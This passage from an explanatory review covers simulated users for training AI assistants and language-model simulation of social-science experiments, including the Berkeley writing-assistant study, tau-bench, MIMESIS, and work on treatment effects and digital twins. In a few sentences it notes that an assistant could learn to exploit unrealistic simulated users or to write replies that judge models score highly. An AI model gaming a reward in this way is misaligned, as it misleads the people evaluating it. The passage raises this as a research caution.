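When Fickinger and colleagues fitted a distribution of simulators to recordings of one robot, the distribution's spread shrank towards zero as the recordings accumulated, because the robot had one true set of parameters. A distribution fitted to customers should keep its spread however many conversations are recorded, because customers differ from one another. System identification for customers can still mean estimating which kinds exist and how common each is.

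Averages are a poor guide to whether this has worked. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the population and the simulator's error for that group is $d_g$, then

$$\Big|\sum_g w_g d_g\Big|\;\le\;\sum_g w_g\,|d_g|.$$

The left side is the error in the overall average, where mistakes in opposite directions cancel. The right side is the typical error for a group. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded with Americans in 45.2% of tasks overall. A simulated customer with that success rate would have no error on the left side, but it would be off by more than five points for each of the two American groups, too low for one and too high for the other.

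The same thing happened across levels of difficulty. The agent's success rate was 50.0% with simulated customers, less than five points from the American average, but the typical error within a level was 15.1 points. Some of that error arose because the researchers had sorted the tasks by the results of five simulated runs, and the agent may have failed a task all five times by chance. The Carnegie Mellon team reduced this problem by averaging over all its simulators before sorting.

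Conversations with more people from the same online panel would only describe that panel more precisely. If older speakers of African American Vernacular English are missing from it, someone has to recruit them. Such gaps in coverage can usually be fixed, provided someone knows or suspects that the group is missing. Describing individuals in more detail may help too. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) presents a method that learns which information about a user a simulator needs, replacing personas written by hand. The Carnegie Mellon team recommends a cheaper approach, in which developers compare agents broadly in simulation, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents still rank in the same order.

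Such a check also matters because people's behaviour depends on the agent. The team repeated part of its test with an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and five simulated customers kept roughly the same ranking. But no people talked to that agent, so the human data still describe customers facing GPT-5.2. The same people might write longer first messages to an agent that asks fewer questions, or angrier ones, and the existing 495 human conversations can't show which.

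## Writing assistants: trained on simulated users, judged by 283 people

A developer who trains an assistant with simulated users needs to know whether people will prefer the resulting assistant. Comparing simulated customers with real ones shows only how closely they match. A simulator could get the length of messages wrong and still be useful for training, and getting the length right doesn't guarantee that it will be useful.

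In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained copies of one small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, each with a different simulated user. They kept the training algorithm and the scoring the same, then had people write with some of the resulting assistants. The equivalent in robotics is to train one policy in several simulators and run each version on the real robot.

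### The user as the equation of motion

A pendulum simulator uses an equation of motion to compute the next state. In a conversation, the state is everything written so far, $o_t=(u_1,a_1,\dots,u_t)$, where $u$ stands for the user's messages and $a$ for the assistant's replies. Once the assistant has written $a_t$, only the user's next message is still unknown, so

$$P(o_{t+1}\mid o_t,a_t,z)=P_{\text{user}}(u_{t+1}\mid o_t,a_t,z)$$

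where $z$ is the user's goal, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely. The assistant isn't told $z$ and has to infer it from the messages. Replacing one simulated user with another therefore changes the whole "physics" of the conversation. Suh and colleagues argue that role-playing simulators make this physics nearly deterministic, because their replies are so predictable. People rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated, so they take conversations to places that an assistant trained with a role-player has never been.

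The formula leaves out any beliefs the user has about the assistant that don't come from the conversation or the goal. This simplification is reasonable when the user wants help with a blog post, but it wouldn't be if the user suspected the assistant of trying to sell them something.

Each simulated conversation lasted at most five user messages, as do 91% of the real conversations in WildChat. Two other language models then rated the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average of their ratings was the reward. Unlike the assistant, the judges knew the user's goal. The training algorithm ran five conversations from the same starting point and made the assistant more likely to give the replies from those that scored above the group's average. One training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

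### Four simulated users

The main experiment used four simulators, all built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. Each received a short summary of what a real WildChat user had wanted.

- The plain role-player writes every message itself. Its prompt tells it to be vague at first, put in little effort and make occasional mistakes.
- The role-player with real openings starts with the first message a WildChat user actually sent and makes up the rest.
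- The role-player with personas also starts with a real message, but its prompt changes from one conversation to the next. It may play someone impatient, someone who types carelessly, or someone who asks side questions that the assistant can't answer.
- The fine-tuned simulator starts with a real message too. The researchers trained it further on the users' side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations, including the point at which each user stopped writing.

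Personas required a small change to the training, so the researchers gave all five conversations in a group the same persona. If only one had an impatient user, its low score might reflect the user and not the assistant's replies. Similarly, an engineer comparing walking policies would test them on the same floor.

### What people preferred

The 283 participants each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Before writing, they picked a topic from a list, so that they could write about something familiar, and answered a few questions about it, such as who the audience was. They then sent at least five messages, and two anonymous assistants replied to each one side by side. Participants chose the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply.

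The study compared three assistants: the original without this training, one trained with the plain role-player, and one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. At least 90 people compared each pair. The win rates count a tie as half a win.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the plain role-player, against the original | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
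| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the original | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the plain role-player | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training on 100,000 conversations with a role-player produced no improvement that people could detect, but training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a modest one. Participants often described the better assistant as more personal and more aware of what they had said earlier, though some found its responses too long or too literary when they wanted something short. They often called the assistant trained with the role-player stiff and too fond of bullet points.

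One assistant was trained with a plain role-player that invented its opening messages, and the other with a fine-tuned simulator that started with real ones, so the study with people can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of real openings. Participants didn't try the assistants trained with real openings alone or with personas.

The side-by-side format also limits what the win rates show. Each conversation continued from the preferred reply, so both assistants soon had to answer a conversation that the other had partly written. This is a fair test of individual replies but a weaker test of how well an assistant guides a whole conversation, for example by asking an early question that leads to a better reply three messages later.

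### Personas, larger models and no simulator at all

Suh and colleagues compared all the assistants on WildBench, an automated benchmark of 1,024 real conversations from WildChat that were kept out of training. The assistant writes only the final reply in each conversation. Three language models not used in the training then check that reply against a list of requirements written for the conversation. The lists have about 11 requirements on average.

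| Assistant trained with | Requirements met | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|
| No further training (the original) | 51.1% | |
| Plain role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Real openings account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the plain role-player and the fine-tuned simulator, so some of the advantage people saw may also have come from the openings. Personas added another 1.1 points, but in a direct comparison, the assistant trained with them beat the one trained with real openings alone only 51.0% of the time, which could be chance. The assistant trained with personas lost to the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58.5% of the time.

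The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the plain role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points. There was no significant difference in mathematics and programming. A realistic simulated user probably matters less in those subjects because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who asked for it.

The researchers repeated the persona training with newer, larger role-players of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of the requirements, compared with 57.7% before, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters made no clear difference, but the assistant trained with the 32-billion simulator beat the one trained with the 14-billion simulator 56.8% of the time.

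The larger fine-tuned models also predicted real users' messages better. The usual measure of this is perplexity,

$$\exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i)\Big)$$

where $p(w_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th word or word fragment that a user actually wrote. Lower is better, and it fell from 4.85 to 4.22 to 4.01 as the simulators grew. A role-player has no such target. Additional computing power can make its messages more fluent, but nothing in its prompt corrects it when a real user would have written something clumsier. The role-player's shortcoming therefore looks like a failure in principle as long as the developer only enlarges the model, and it becomes a failure of effort once there are records of real users to train on. Three sizes of model are too few to establish a general rule, and even the largest role-player was small compared with the leading models of 2026.

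The records of real conversations may matter more than the simulation. The researchers also trained an assistant without any simulated user, by having it write single replies at various points in real WildChat conversations and having the same judges score each reply. This assistant met 61.0% of WildBench's requirements, practically the same as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, and beat every assistant trained with a role-player. WildBench favours this method because it also tests single replies to recorded conversations. In simulated conversations of several turns, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100. Nobody has compared these two assistants in tests with people, so it remains uncertain how much simulating users helps beyond learning from their records.

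### Testing an assistant with other simulators

Studies with people are expensive, so developers would like a cheaper way to tell when an assistant has adapted too closely to its simulated user. One option is to test it with simulators it didn't train with. Suh and colleagues tested every assistant with every simulator, using goals from conversations they had held back. They also added a fifth simulator, fine-tuned on a later, non-overlapping set of WildChat conversations. The table gives the judges' average scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

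| Tested with | Original | Trained with plain role-player | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
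| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores are only comparable within a row, because some simulated users are easier to satisfy. In the first row, the assistant trained with the plain role-player scored 88.5 and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7. A developer who tested only with the role-player would conclude that the choice of training simulator made no difference. When tested with the second fine-tuned simulator, the same two assistants were 9.8 points apart, and people also preferred the one that scored higher in that test.

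When the fine-tuned simulator was the user, the assistant trained with real openings fell further behind with each turn. It kept reaching situations it had never practised, like a robot that drifts off course. When the user was the role-player it had trained with, the gap stayed about the same.

The table also shows that agreement among simulators can mislead. With all five simulated users, including the two fine-tuned ones, the assistant trained with the plain role-player scored 12 to 20 points higher than the original, but people could not tell that it was any better.

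The simulators may not account for all of this. The two judge models that provided the training reward also produced the scores in the table. If an assistant has learned to write replies that these models score highly, perhaps longer or tidier ones, its score rises whichever simulated user it talks to. On WildBench, where other models were the judges, the same assistant met only 2.5 points more of the requirements than the original. The participants' tasks were also different, since they asked only for help with writing.

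A low score with an unfamiliar simulator is therefore a useful warning, particularly if that simulator was fitted to real users. High scores with every simulator are weaker evidence, because the simulators and judges can share mistakes. The two fine-tuned simulators, for instance, came from the same base model and the same chat website. Mehri and colleagues also found that simulators from different developers tend to resemble one another more than they resemble people.

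### Personas as domain randomization

Giving a simulated user a new persona in each conversation is a form of domain randomization. As with the simulated cooks, nobody has a list of the ways people differ.

Software is easier to randomize than a simulated user. An agent that books flights depends on databases and network connections, which can time out, return an error or leave out a field. An engineer can list most of these faults, trigger them at random and know exactly what each one does. The effect of telling a simulated user to "be impatient" is less predictable. Phan and colleagues cite work in which hand-written instructions like this produced exaggerated behaviour that varied with the underlying language model.

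*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a way to fit the personas to real people. A program writes ten personas for each customer-service task, a language model plays them, and another language model revises the program over dozens of rounds. The method keeps revisions whose simulated customers resemble real ones. For the shop and airline tasks from τ-bench, it compares the simulated customers with those in the 495 human conversations that the Carnegie Mellon team had collected.

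The program summarizes each customer's behaviour in 19 numbers, such as words per message and how often the customer objects. A classifier estimates from these numbers how likely the customer is to be human. A second measure checks whether the group of personas covers the range of real customers. If $F$ is the set of simulated customers for a task and $H$ the set of real ones, the error is

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\min_{f\in F}\lVert h-f\rVert+\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\min_{h\in H}\lVert f-h\rVert.$$

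The first term is large when some real customers have no similar persona, and the second is large when some personas behave unlike any real customer. A measure of how much the personas differ from one another, like the one used for the cooks, would miss both problems.

In a blind test, 16 people judged the customer to be human in 80.4% of transcripts with these personas, compared with 80.0% for real customers and 46.5% for the standard simulated customer. The researchers then trained two versions of an agent on successful simulated conversations, one with only the standard customer and the other with a mixture that included the personas. The version trained on the mixture did better with four difficult simulated customers that it hadn't trained with.

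The researchers also tested both agents with people. In 239 chats with 36 participants, the agent trained with personas completed 36.4% of its tasks and the other agent 29.5%. The paper calls this a 23% improvement, which is the relative increase; the difference is 6.9 percentage points. If each agent had about half the chats, the standard error of that difference would be around six points, so chance could easily explain it. A comparison within tasks was more favourable to the agent trained with personas, giving it about twice the odds of success. That agent also took unwanted actions in fewer chats (10.2% versus 18.6%).

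During the chat, a language model suggested what these participants might say next and how they might behave, but they were free to ignore the suggestions. The suggestions stopped them from reciting their whole script in the first message, but may also have made them behave more like simulated customers. The result is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that randomized personas can transfer to people.

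Phan and colleagues put the variety into the simulator's training instead of its prompt. They started with 2,155 conversations in which users had also reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies. From these they derived 13 kinds of behaviour, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned, adding requirements once the assistant has made progress, or not answering its questions. Their simulator, MIMESIS, then practised these behaviours in customer-service scenarios, with the reward

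$$r=\frac{2.0\,e+1.5\,p+1.0\,n+0.5\,c}{5}$$

where $e$ scores whether the behaviour occurs, $p$ whether it comes at a suitable moment, $n$ whether the conversation sounds natural, and $c$ whether it fits the facts of the scenario. A third of the scenarios called for no special behaviour, so the simulator didn't learn to be difficult all the time. The score for timing addresses a weakness of prompts that only match how often people complain or hesitate.

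Training halved the reward when the simulator described its behaviour instead of showing it. At the start, the 9-billion-parameter version did this in 41% of conversations, with remarks like "as a frustrated customer, I will now", but it had largely stopped after 50 training steps.

MIMESIS also came close to people in how difficult it made the agent's job. On τ-bench, its calibration error was 0.069, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5 and a difference of 0.081 between groups of people. This matters for training because an agent that never asks for an order number will still be rewarded if the simulated customer always volunteers it.

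Agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.54 across eight kinds of task and nine unfamiliar simulators, compared with 26.10 for agents trained with GPT-5.5. The improvement appeared with all nine simulators, so the agents probably hadn't merely adapted to MIMESIS. But no people tested these agents, and the five simulators at Berkeley also all showed an improvement that people didn't notice.

### Why fine-tuned simulators did badly on τ-bench

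These results seem to conflict with the Carnegie Mellon team's comparison of simulated customers, in which all four specialized simulators scored below the best prompted models on the User-Sim Index. One of the four, UserLM-8B, was fine-tuned on WildChat in much the same way as the Berkeley simulator.

The tasks explain part of this. A customer in τ-bench has to follow detailed instructions about orders, prices and second choices, and a model that has learned to write like a ChatGPT user isn't necessarily good at that. For the writing assistants, the simulator needed only a one-sentence goal and the conversation so far. Suh and colleagues expect their simulator to struggle on τ-bench because customers there write differently and the instructions are long.

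The prompted models also differed greatly in size. The Berkeley role-players had at most 32 billion parameters, while the best prompted customers on τ-bench were much larger commercial or open models. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator won 57.4% of the time against the one trained with the largest Berkeley role-player. That result doesn't show that a small fine-tuned simulator is better for training than one of the much larger prompted models. The comparison between MIMESIS and GPT-5.5 suggests that it can be, but that test didn't involve any people.

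The Berkeley team compared nine measures of how closely simulators resemble people with how well the resulting assistants did on WildBench. Simulators that matched people's message lengths, or that stopped writing when a real user would have stopped, tended to produce better assistants. Role-players almost never ended a conversation themselves. Matching people's word lengths or use of capital letters had no clear relation to the assistants' quality. An index that averages many such behaviours can therefore rank one simulator above another that would train a better assistant.

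Newer fine-tuned simulators have also weakened the original finding. When Phan and colleagues recalculated the index without its survey questions, GPT-5.5 scored 76.7. The fine-tuned simulators Osim-8B (80.4) and MIMESIS (80.2) scored higher, while Ditto-8B (70.8) and Sotopia-7B (61.3) scored lower. Fine-tuning on human conversations evidently doesn't guarantee a realistic customer, and much depends on which conversations the developers choose and what further training they add.

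The most likely explanation is that simulators learn much more from records of people doing something similar to the task than from records of other activities. One test, which none of these studies ran, would be to train agents for τ-bench with both kinds of simulator and then have real customers use them.

### A simulator that must keep up with the assistant

The fine-tuned simulator learned how people respond to the replies in its records. As training changes the assistant, its replies become less like those, and the simulator has to continue conversations unlike any it has seen. Suh and colleagues warn that it may then write unrealistic messages, and that the assistant could learn to exploit them. The same lack of coverage led the Google team to refit its table tennis player after each new policy.

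They suggest starting each simulated conversation from a real one and continuing it for only a turn or two, so that errors have little time to build up. Model-based robot learning does the same. But an assistant trained this way might never learn to ask a question whose benefit comes several turns later. The alternative is to release the improved assistant, record how people respond and retrain the simulator, which brings back much of the data collection that simulation was supposed to avoid.

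The records are also getting old. The first fine-tuned simulator was trained on conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. The second was trained on later conversations, about 90% of them with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 mini, and the assistant still did well with it. Neither set includes conversations with the newly trained assistant or the leading assistants of 2026, and people who have come to expect more from an assistant may write to it differently.

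## Simulated experiments: matching people's answers but not their responses to change

Retraining an assistant changes how it acts, and a policy that chooses between actions has to predict what people would do after each one. Social scientists usually answer such questions about cause and effect with randomized experiments, in which chance decides who gets a treatment, such as a leaflet or a lower price. Some now run the same experiments with language models playing the participants, so researchers can compare simulated effects with real ones.

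### How two small errors make a wrong effect

Suppose a town wants to know whether a letter about drought would make residents more willing to save water. The average treatment effect is

$$\tau=\mathbb E[Y(1)]-\mathbb E[Y(0)]$$

where $Y(1)$ is a resident's willingness, on a scale from 0 to 100, if the letter arrives, and $Y(0)$ is the same resident's willingness if it doesn't.

| | Without the letter | With the letter | Average of both | Effect |
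|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 50 | 54 | 52 | +4 |
| Simulator | 53 | 51 | 52 | −2 |

The simulator is never more than three points off, and its overall average is exactly right. But it predicts that the letter would backfire.

Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, states the general rule. If the simulated average is within $\varepsilon_0$ of the human average without the treatment, and within $\varepsilon_1$ of it with the treatment, then

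$$|\tau_{\text{sim}}-\tau_{\text{human}}|\le\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1.$$

In the example, the two errors add up to six points, which is more than the letter's effect. If the simulator matched both averages exactly, it would also get the effect right. In practice, developers accept approximate matches, and often their only real answers come from people who never received the treatment. More answers from those people wouldn't reveal the treatment's effect, just as more recordings of a pendulum hanging at rest wouldn't reveal its mass.

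### Climate messages in 62 countries

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) measured both kinds of accuracy on the same simulated people. Their human data came from an experiment that randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 interventions or to none. For example, some participants read that climate scientists agree with one another, and others wrote a letter to a future generation. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, using a task that could get up to eight trees planted.

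Li and Ji gave three small language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) a profile of each participant, including details such as age, education, household appliances and political views. If the person had received an intervention, the prompt also contained its text. The models then predicted the person's answers. For comparison, Li and Ji fitted two standard regression methods to real answers. The table gives errors in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

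| Method | Average error in a person's answers | Average error in the effects |
|---|---|---|
| Two regressions | 23.0 and 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |
| Language models, standard prompt | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Language models, with six real examples | 22.8 to 25.0 | larger than with the standard prompt in 8 of 9 cases |
| Language models, reasoning from values to actions | mixed changes | 5.4 to 5.8 |

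With the standard prompt, the language models were about 7% worse than the regressions at predicting answers, but their errors in estimating the effects were more than twice as large. The two measures can differ because they are sensitive to different mistakes. A simulator that adds five points to everyone's answer still estimates the effect correctly. A mistake that occurs only when the prompt contains the intervention may be small compared with the usual error for one person, but it directly changes the estimated effect. The comparison puts the language models at somewhat of a disadvantage, since the regressions were fitted to real answers from the project. However, a regression couldn't predict the effect of a twelfth message from its text.

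The results for prompts are more worrying, because developers choose prompts all the time. Li and Ji compared candidate prompts on people who had received no intervention, as a developer would have to before running an experiment. The prompt with six real examples predicted these people's answers best, but it made estimates of the intervention's effects worse in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. With Claude 3 Haiku, the error for tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. This happened even though the examples for a treated participant came from other treated people, and so contained real information about behaviour after the treatment.

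Accuracy in predicting a country's answers was also a poor guide to accuracy in predicting effects there. The rank correlation between the two errors was 0.10, where 1 would mean that both ranked the countries in the same order and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. Li and Ji also found no consistent relationship in two further experiments, with 20,785 participants in all.

Li and Ji suspect that the models infer what people do from what people think. The correlation between belief in climate change and planting trees was only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt that told the models to reason from values to actions raised the same correlation to 0.75 yet produced the most accurate predictions of the interventions' effects. In another test, they rewrote three of the interventions to argue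 the opposite case. The predicted effects on belief and policy support generally moved in the right direction, but those on tree planting followed no consistent pattern.

These results cover only climate messages and small models that were old by 2026. Larger models may well do better, but developers would still have to check the effects directly, because these results give no evidence that realistic answers can replace that check.

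### Sixteen personas and a generous test

Nakajima's study shows how little a loose test can establish. GPT-4.1 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The chance of another round was 10% in one condition and 90% in the other. A high chance gives players a reason to cooperate, since a partner can retaliate later. Sixteen personas, built from two age groups and three pairs of traits such as patient or impulsive, played six games in each condition.

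Before collecting the data, Nakajima set a target range of 36% to 63% for first-round cooperation, using human results as a broad reference. With two wordings of the instructions, there were four conditions. The averages were 34.9%, 42.7%, 43.2% and 50.5%, so three were within the range and one was about a percentage point below it.

By the rule about adding errors, two averages inside that range could differ by anything from −27 to +27 percentage points. Raising the chance of another round had a measured effect of about +8 points under either wording, with a 95% interval from roughly −17 to +33. Although the personas had nearly passed the test, it was still unclear whether they responded to the treatment at all. Nakajima had no people playing the same game, so the study doesn't show that the effect was wrong, only that the test could not have detected a wrong effect. Much of the imprecision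 comes from too little effort, and running more personas and more games would reduce it.

The averages also combined two very different groups of personas. In one condition, the eight personas with mostly cooperative traits cooperated 86.5% of the time and the other eight 14.6%. By choosing how many of each to include, a designer could produce almost any average in between, even if the model were useless for predicting how people behave.

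The wording of the instructions also mattered a great deal. Without a persona, GPT-4.1 cooperated in none of 40 first moves. After Nakajima paraphrased and moved the sentence about the chance of another round, the model cooperated in 37 of 40. A simulated treatment is always presented as text, and the model may respond to the wording more than to what it describes.

### When the treatment changes the person

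*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes how a simulated experiment could produce wrong effects even when the model predicts people's behaviour well. In a human experiment, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average. In a simulated experiment, the researcher can give both groups exactly the same persona, but the simulated people may still differ between groups. "A 30-year-old man" describes millions of people, and the model fills in the rest from everything in the prompt, including the treatment.

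Their example compares two health coaches. The model may reply as a serious athlete if one coach talks about exercise in technical terms, and as someone who rarely exercises if the other keeps to generalities. The researcher then ends up comparing two different men, even though both conversations started with the same persona.

Let $L$ be the traits in the persona, $x$ the traits it leaves out, and $a$ the treatment. A randomized experiment on people estimates

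$$\mathbb E[Y(a)\mid L]=\sum_x \mathbb E[Y\mid a,x,L]\;P(x\mid L)$$

while a simulation computes

$$\mathbb E[Y\mid a,L]=\sum_x \mathbb E[Y\mid a,x,L]\;P(x\mid a,L).$$

They differ only in the last factor. In the simulation, the mix of unstated traits may depend on the treatment.

Suppose athletes give both coaches 6 out of 10, other men give both 8, and half of all 30-year-old men are athletes. Both coaches would then average 7. If the model makes 80% of the men athletes when the coach is technical and 20% when the coach is general, the technical coach averages 6.4 and the general coach 7.6. The general coach appears to be 1.2 points better only because the mix of men answering has changed.

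The mathematics here is sound and describes ordinary selection bias, but it doesn't show that language models behave this way. Lin and colleagues argue that they should, because models learn mostly from records in which people chose their own circumstances, and in such records technical coaches do have more athletic clients. This claim needs testing, because models also learn from descriptions of randomized experiments, and further training may change what they infer.

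The test asks about things the treatment can't change. In one experiment, simulated people read a leading statement before a political question. In separate copies of the conversation, the researchers asked about their race, citizenship, party and views on other questions. They compared the answers under the two treatments with the total variation distance

$$\mathrm{TVD}=\frac12\sum_z\big|P(z\mid a=1,L)-P(z\mid a=0,L)\big|$$

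which is 0 if the answers $z$ are distributed identically and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Most of the models showed substantial differences. The same happened with many models when an assistant praised or criticized a book or film and the simulated person then answered questions about themselves.

This is good evidence that the simulated person changes, but it doesn't measure how much of an effect is spurious. Chance alone keeps the distance above zero in a finite sample. A leading statement might also change what real people say about their politics, so only questions about things like race and citizenship are safe to use. But those questions are less sensitive. In the book experiment, the answers to them barely changed for some models while the estimated effect kept changing.

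Lin and colleagues address this by adding detail to the persona, so that the model has less to guess about the person from the treatment. After both versions of the treatment, they ask the simulated person a further question, pick one of the answers at random, and add it to the persona for both versions. They then repeat the experiment with the longer persona and check whether the distance has fallen. Drawing from both versions keeps the added traits from favouring either one.

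In the political survey, adding questions about region, income, education and marital status at first increased the differences for several models, but questions written for the particular treatment and outcome reduced them. In the conversations about books and films, the remedy worked for many models but hardly at all for GPT-OSS-20B. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had earlier connected the problem to blinding, the practice of not telling participants which treatments an experiment compares. Blinding is good practice with people, but it leaves a model to infer why the prompt differs. They report that adapting such practices to language models eases the problem.

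Lin and colleagues' estimated effects stopped changing much after several rounds of added traits. Their experiments measure this stability, not whether the estimates match effects in people. Adding traits also affects only one factor of the formula. If the model is wrong about $\mathbb E[Y\mid a,x,L]$, meaning how a particular kind of person responds to the treatment, describing that person more fully won't correct it. Li and Ji's profiles already included political views and perceptions of the scientific consensus, and the simulated effects were still far off.

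### Experiments that a language model predicted well

The best evidence against this comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They tested effects directly by having GPT-4 simulate participants under each condition and subtracting the averages to get predicted effects.

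The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as strongly as people's pooled forecasts did. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, put the correlation at 0.85. The team checked whether published results in GPT-4's training data could explain this, and the correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted publicly by the time that data ended.

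However, the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, which adds that human forecasters exaggerate in the same way. Correlation doesn't measure this error. If three messages have real effects of 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the real effect. A researcher can correct this kind of error by dividing by two, much as changing one number corrects a wrong friction coefficient in a physics simulation.

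This helps explain why these results look so much better than Li and Ji's, who scored the size of each error. The tasks also differed. Ashokkumar and colleagues' main collection consists of survey experiments in one well-documented country, while Li and Ji's largest errors concerned actions in 62 countries. GPT-4's correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, but still comparable to those of pooled experts.

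Exaggeration is a more serious problem when the real effect is zero. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Cui and colleagues, who used language models to simulate 156 published experiments. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A researcher who used such a model to test whether a treatment has any effect would usually find one, whether or not the treatment had a significant effect in people.

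### Digital twins and a model trained on psychology experiments

A digital twin is a simulation of one person, made from what that person has said. Hullman and colleagues summarize the best-known case, in which Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 people at length and gave the interviews to a language model. They measured how often each twin's survey answers matched the person's, and divided this by how often people matched their own answers two weeks later. By this measure, the twins scored 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, a score of 85% would mean that the twins matched 68%.

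That measures answers, not responses to a treatment. Park and colleagues also ran experiments with both the people and their twins and compared how many effects replicated in each group, which is closer to what policymakers need to know. The model's training data could have included descriptions of the survey's typical results and of any experiment already published, but it is very unlikely to have included these particular people's answers.

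Toubia and colleagues (2025) built twins of 2,058 people. On behavioural economics experiments, the twins reached 88% on a similar measure of individual accuracy. But Gui and Toubia report that the project's simulations replicated only about half of the treatment effects across 11 experiments. If the model's training data described some of these experiments, that should have helped it, so its real ability may be lower still. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that a newer study found twins don't yet reproduce the views of the individuals they represent.

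In 2025, Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. They claim it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". According to Hullman and colleagues, the main measure was equivalent to perplexity, applied to participants' choices instead of users' words. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants and whole experiments excluded from the fine-tuning. This rules out memorization of those data, but the underlying language model may still have been trained on published accounts of the experiments.

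Predicting the next choice is easier than simulating a whole session, because the model sees what the person really did after each prediction, so its errors don't accumulate. Binz and colleagues therefore also let Centaur continue from its own earlier choices and compared the resulting sequences with people's. But neither test measures the error in a predicted treatment effect. If a treatment changed one choice in fifty, Centaur could miss the effect completely and its average score would hardly change.

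Fine-tuning can improve predictions of people's answers in new studies. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies it had not seen, the best model's predictions came 36% closer to the distribution of people's answers. This figure again covers only the answers, not how they differ between conditions. But the experiments also contain many such differences, and a developer could train and test a model on those.

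### What would justify trusting a simulated result

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of using a simulation in place of people. In the usual one, which they call heuristic, researchers show that simulated and human results agree in some experiments and then use the simulation alone in others. They may compare averages, individual answers, or the direction of effects, or test whether judges can tell the two apart. None of these checks guarantees that the next result is free of systematic error, so Hullman and colleagues consider this approach suitable for exploring ideas but not for confirming them. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which tests language models in experiments on managing stock and contracts, also warns that a model may match a human effect for the wrong reason.

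Statistical calibration keeps some people in the experiment. Researchers run each condition with a modest number of participants, predict the answers of those same participants, and also simulate a much larger group from the same population. One estimate of the average under treatment $a$ is

$$\hat\mu_a=\bar Y_a+\lambda\,(\bar F_a-\bar f_a)$$

where $\bar Y_a$ is the average of the people's real answers, $\bar f_a$ the average prediction for those people, $\bar F_a$ the average prediction for the large group, and $\lambda$ a weight. The treatment effect is the difference between two such estimates.

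In the drought example, suppose the few residents who received the letter happened to be unusually keen on saving water and averaged 56 instead of 54. The simulator predicts 52.5 for them and 51 for residents in general, which suggests that the sample's average is about 1.5 points too high. With $\lambda=1$, the estimate becomes $56+51-52.5=54.5$. The simulator's error of three points cancels because it appears in both predictions.

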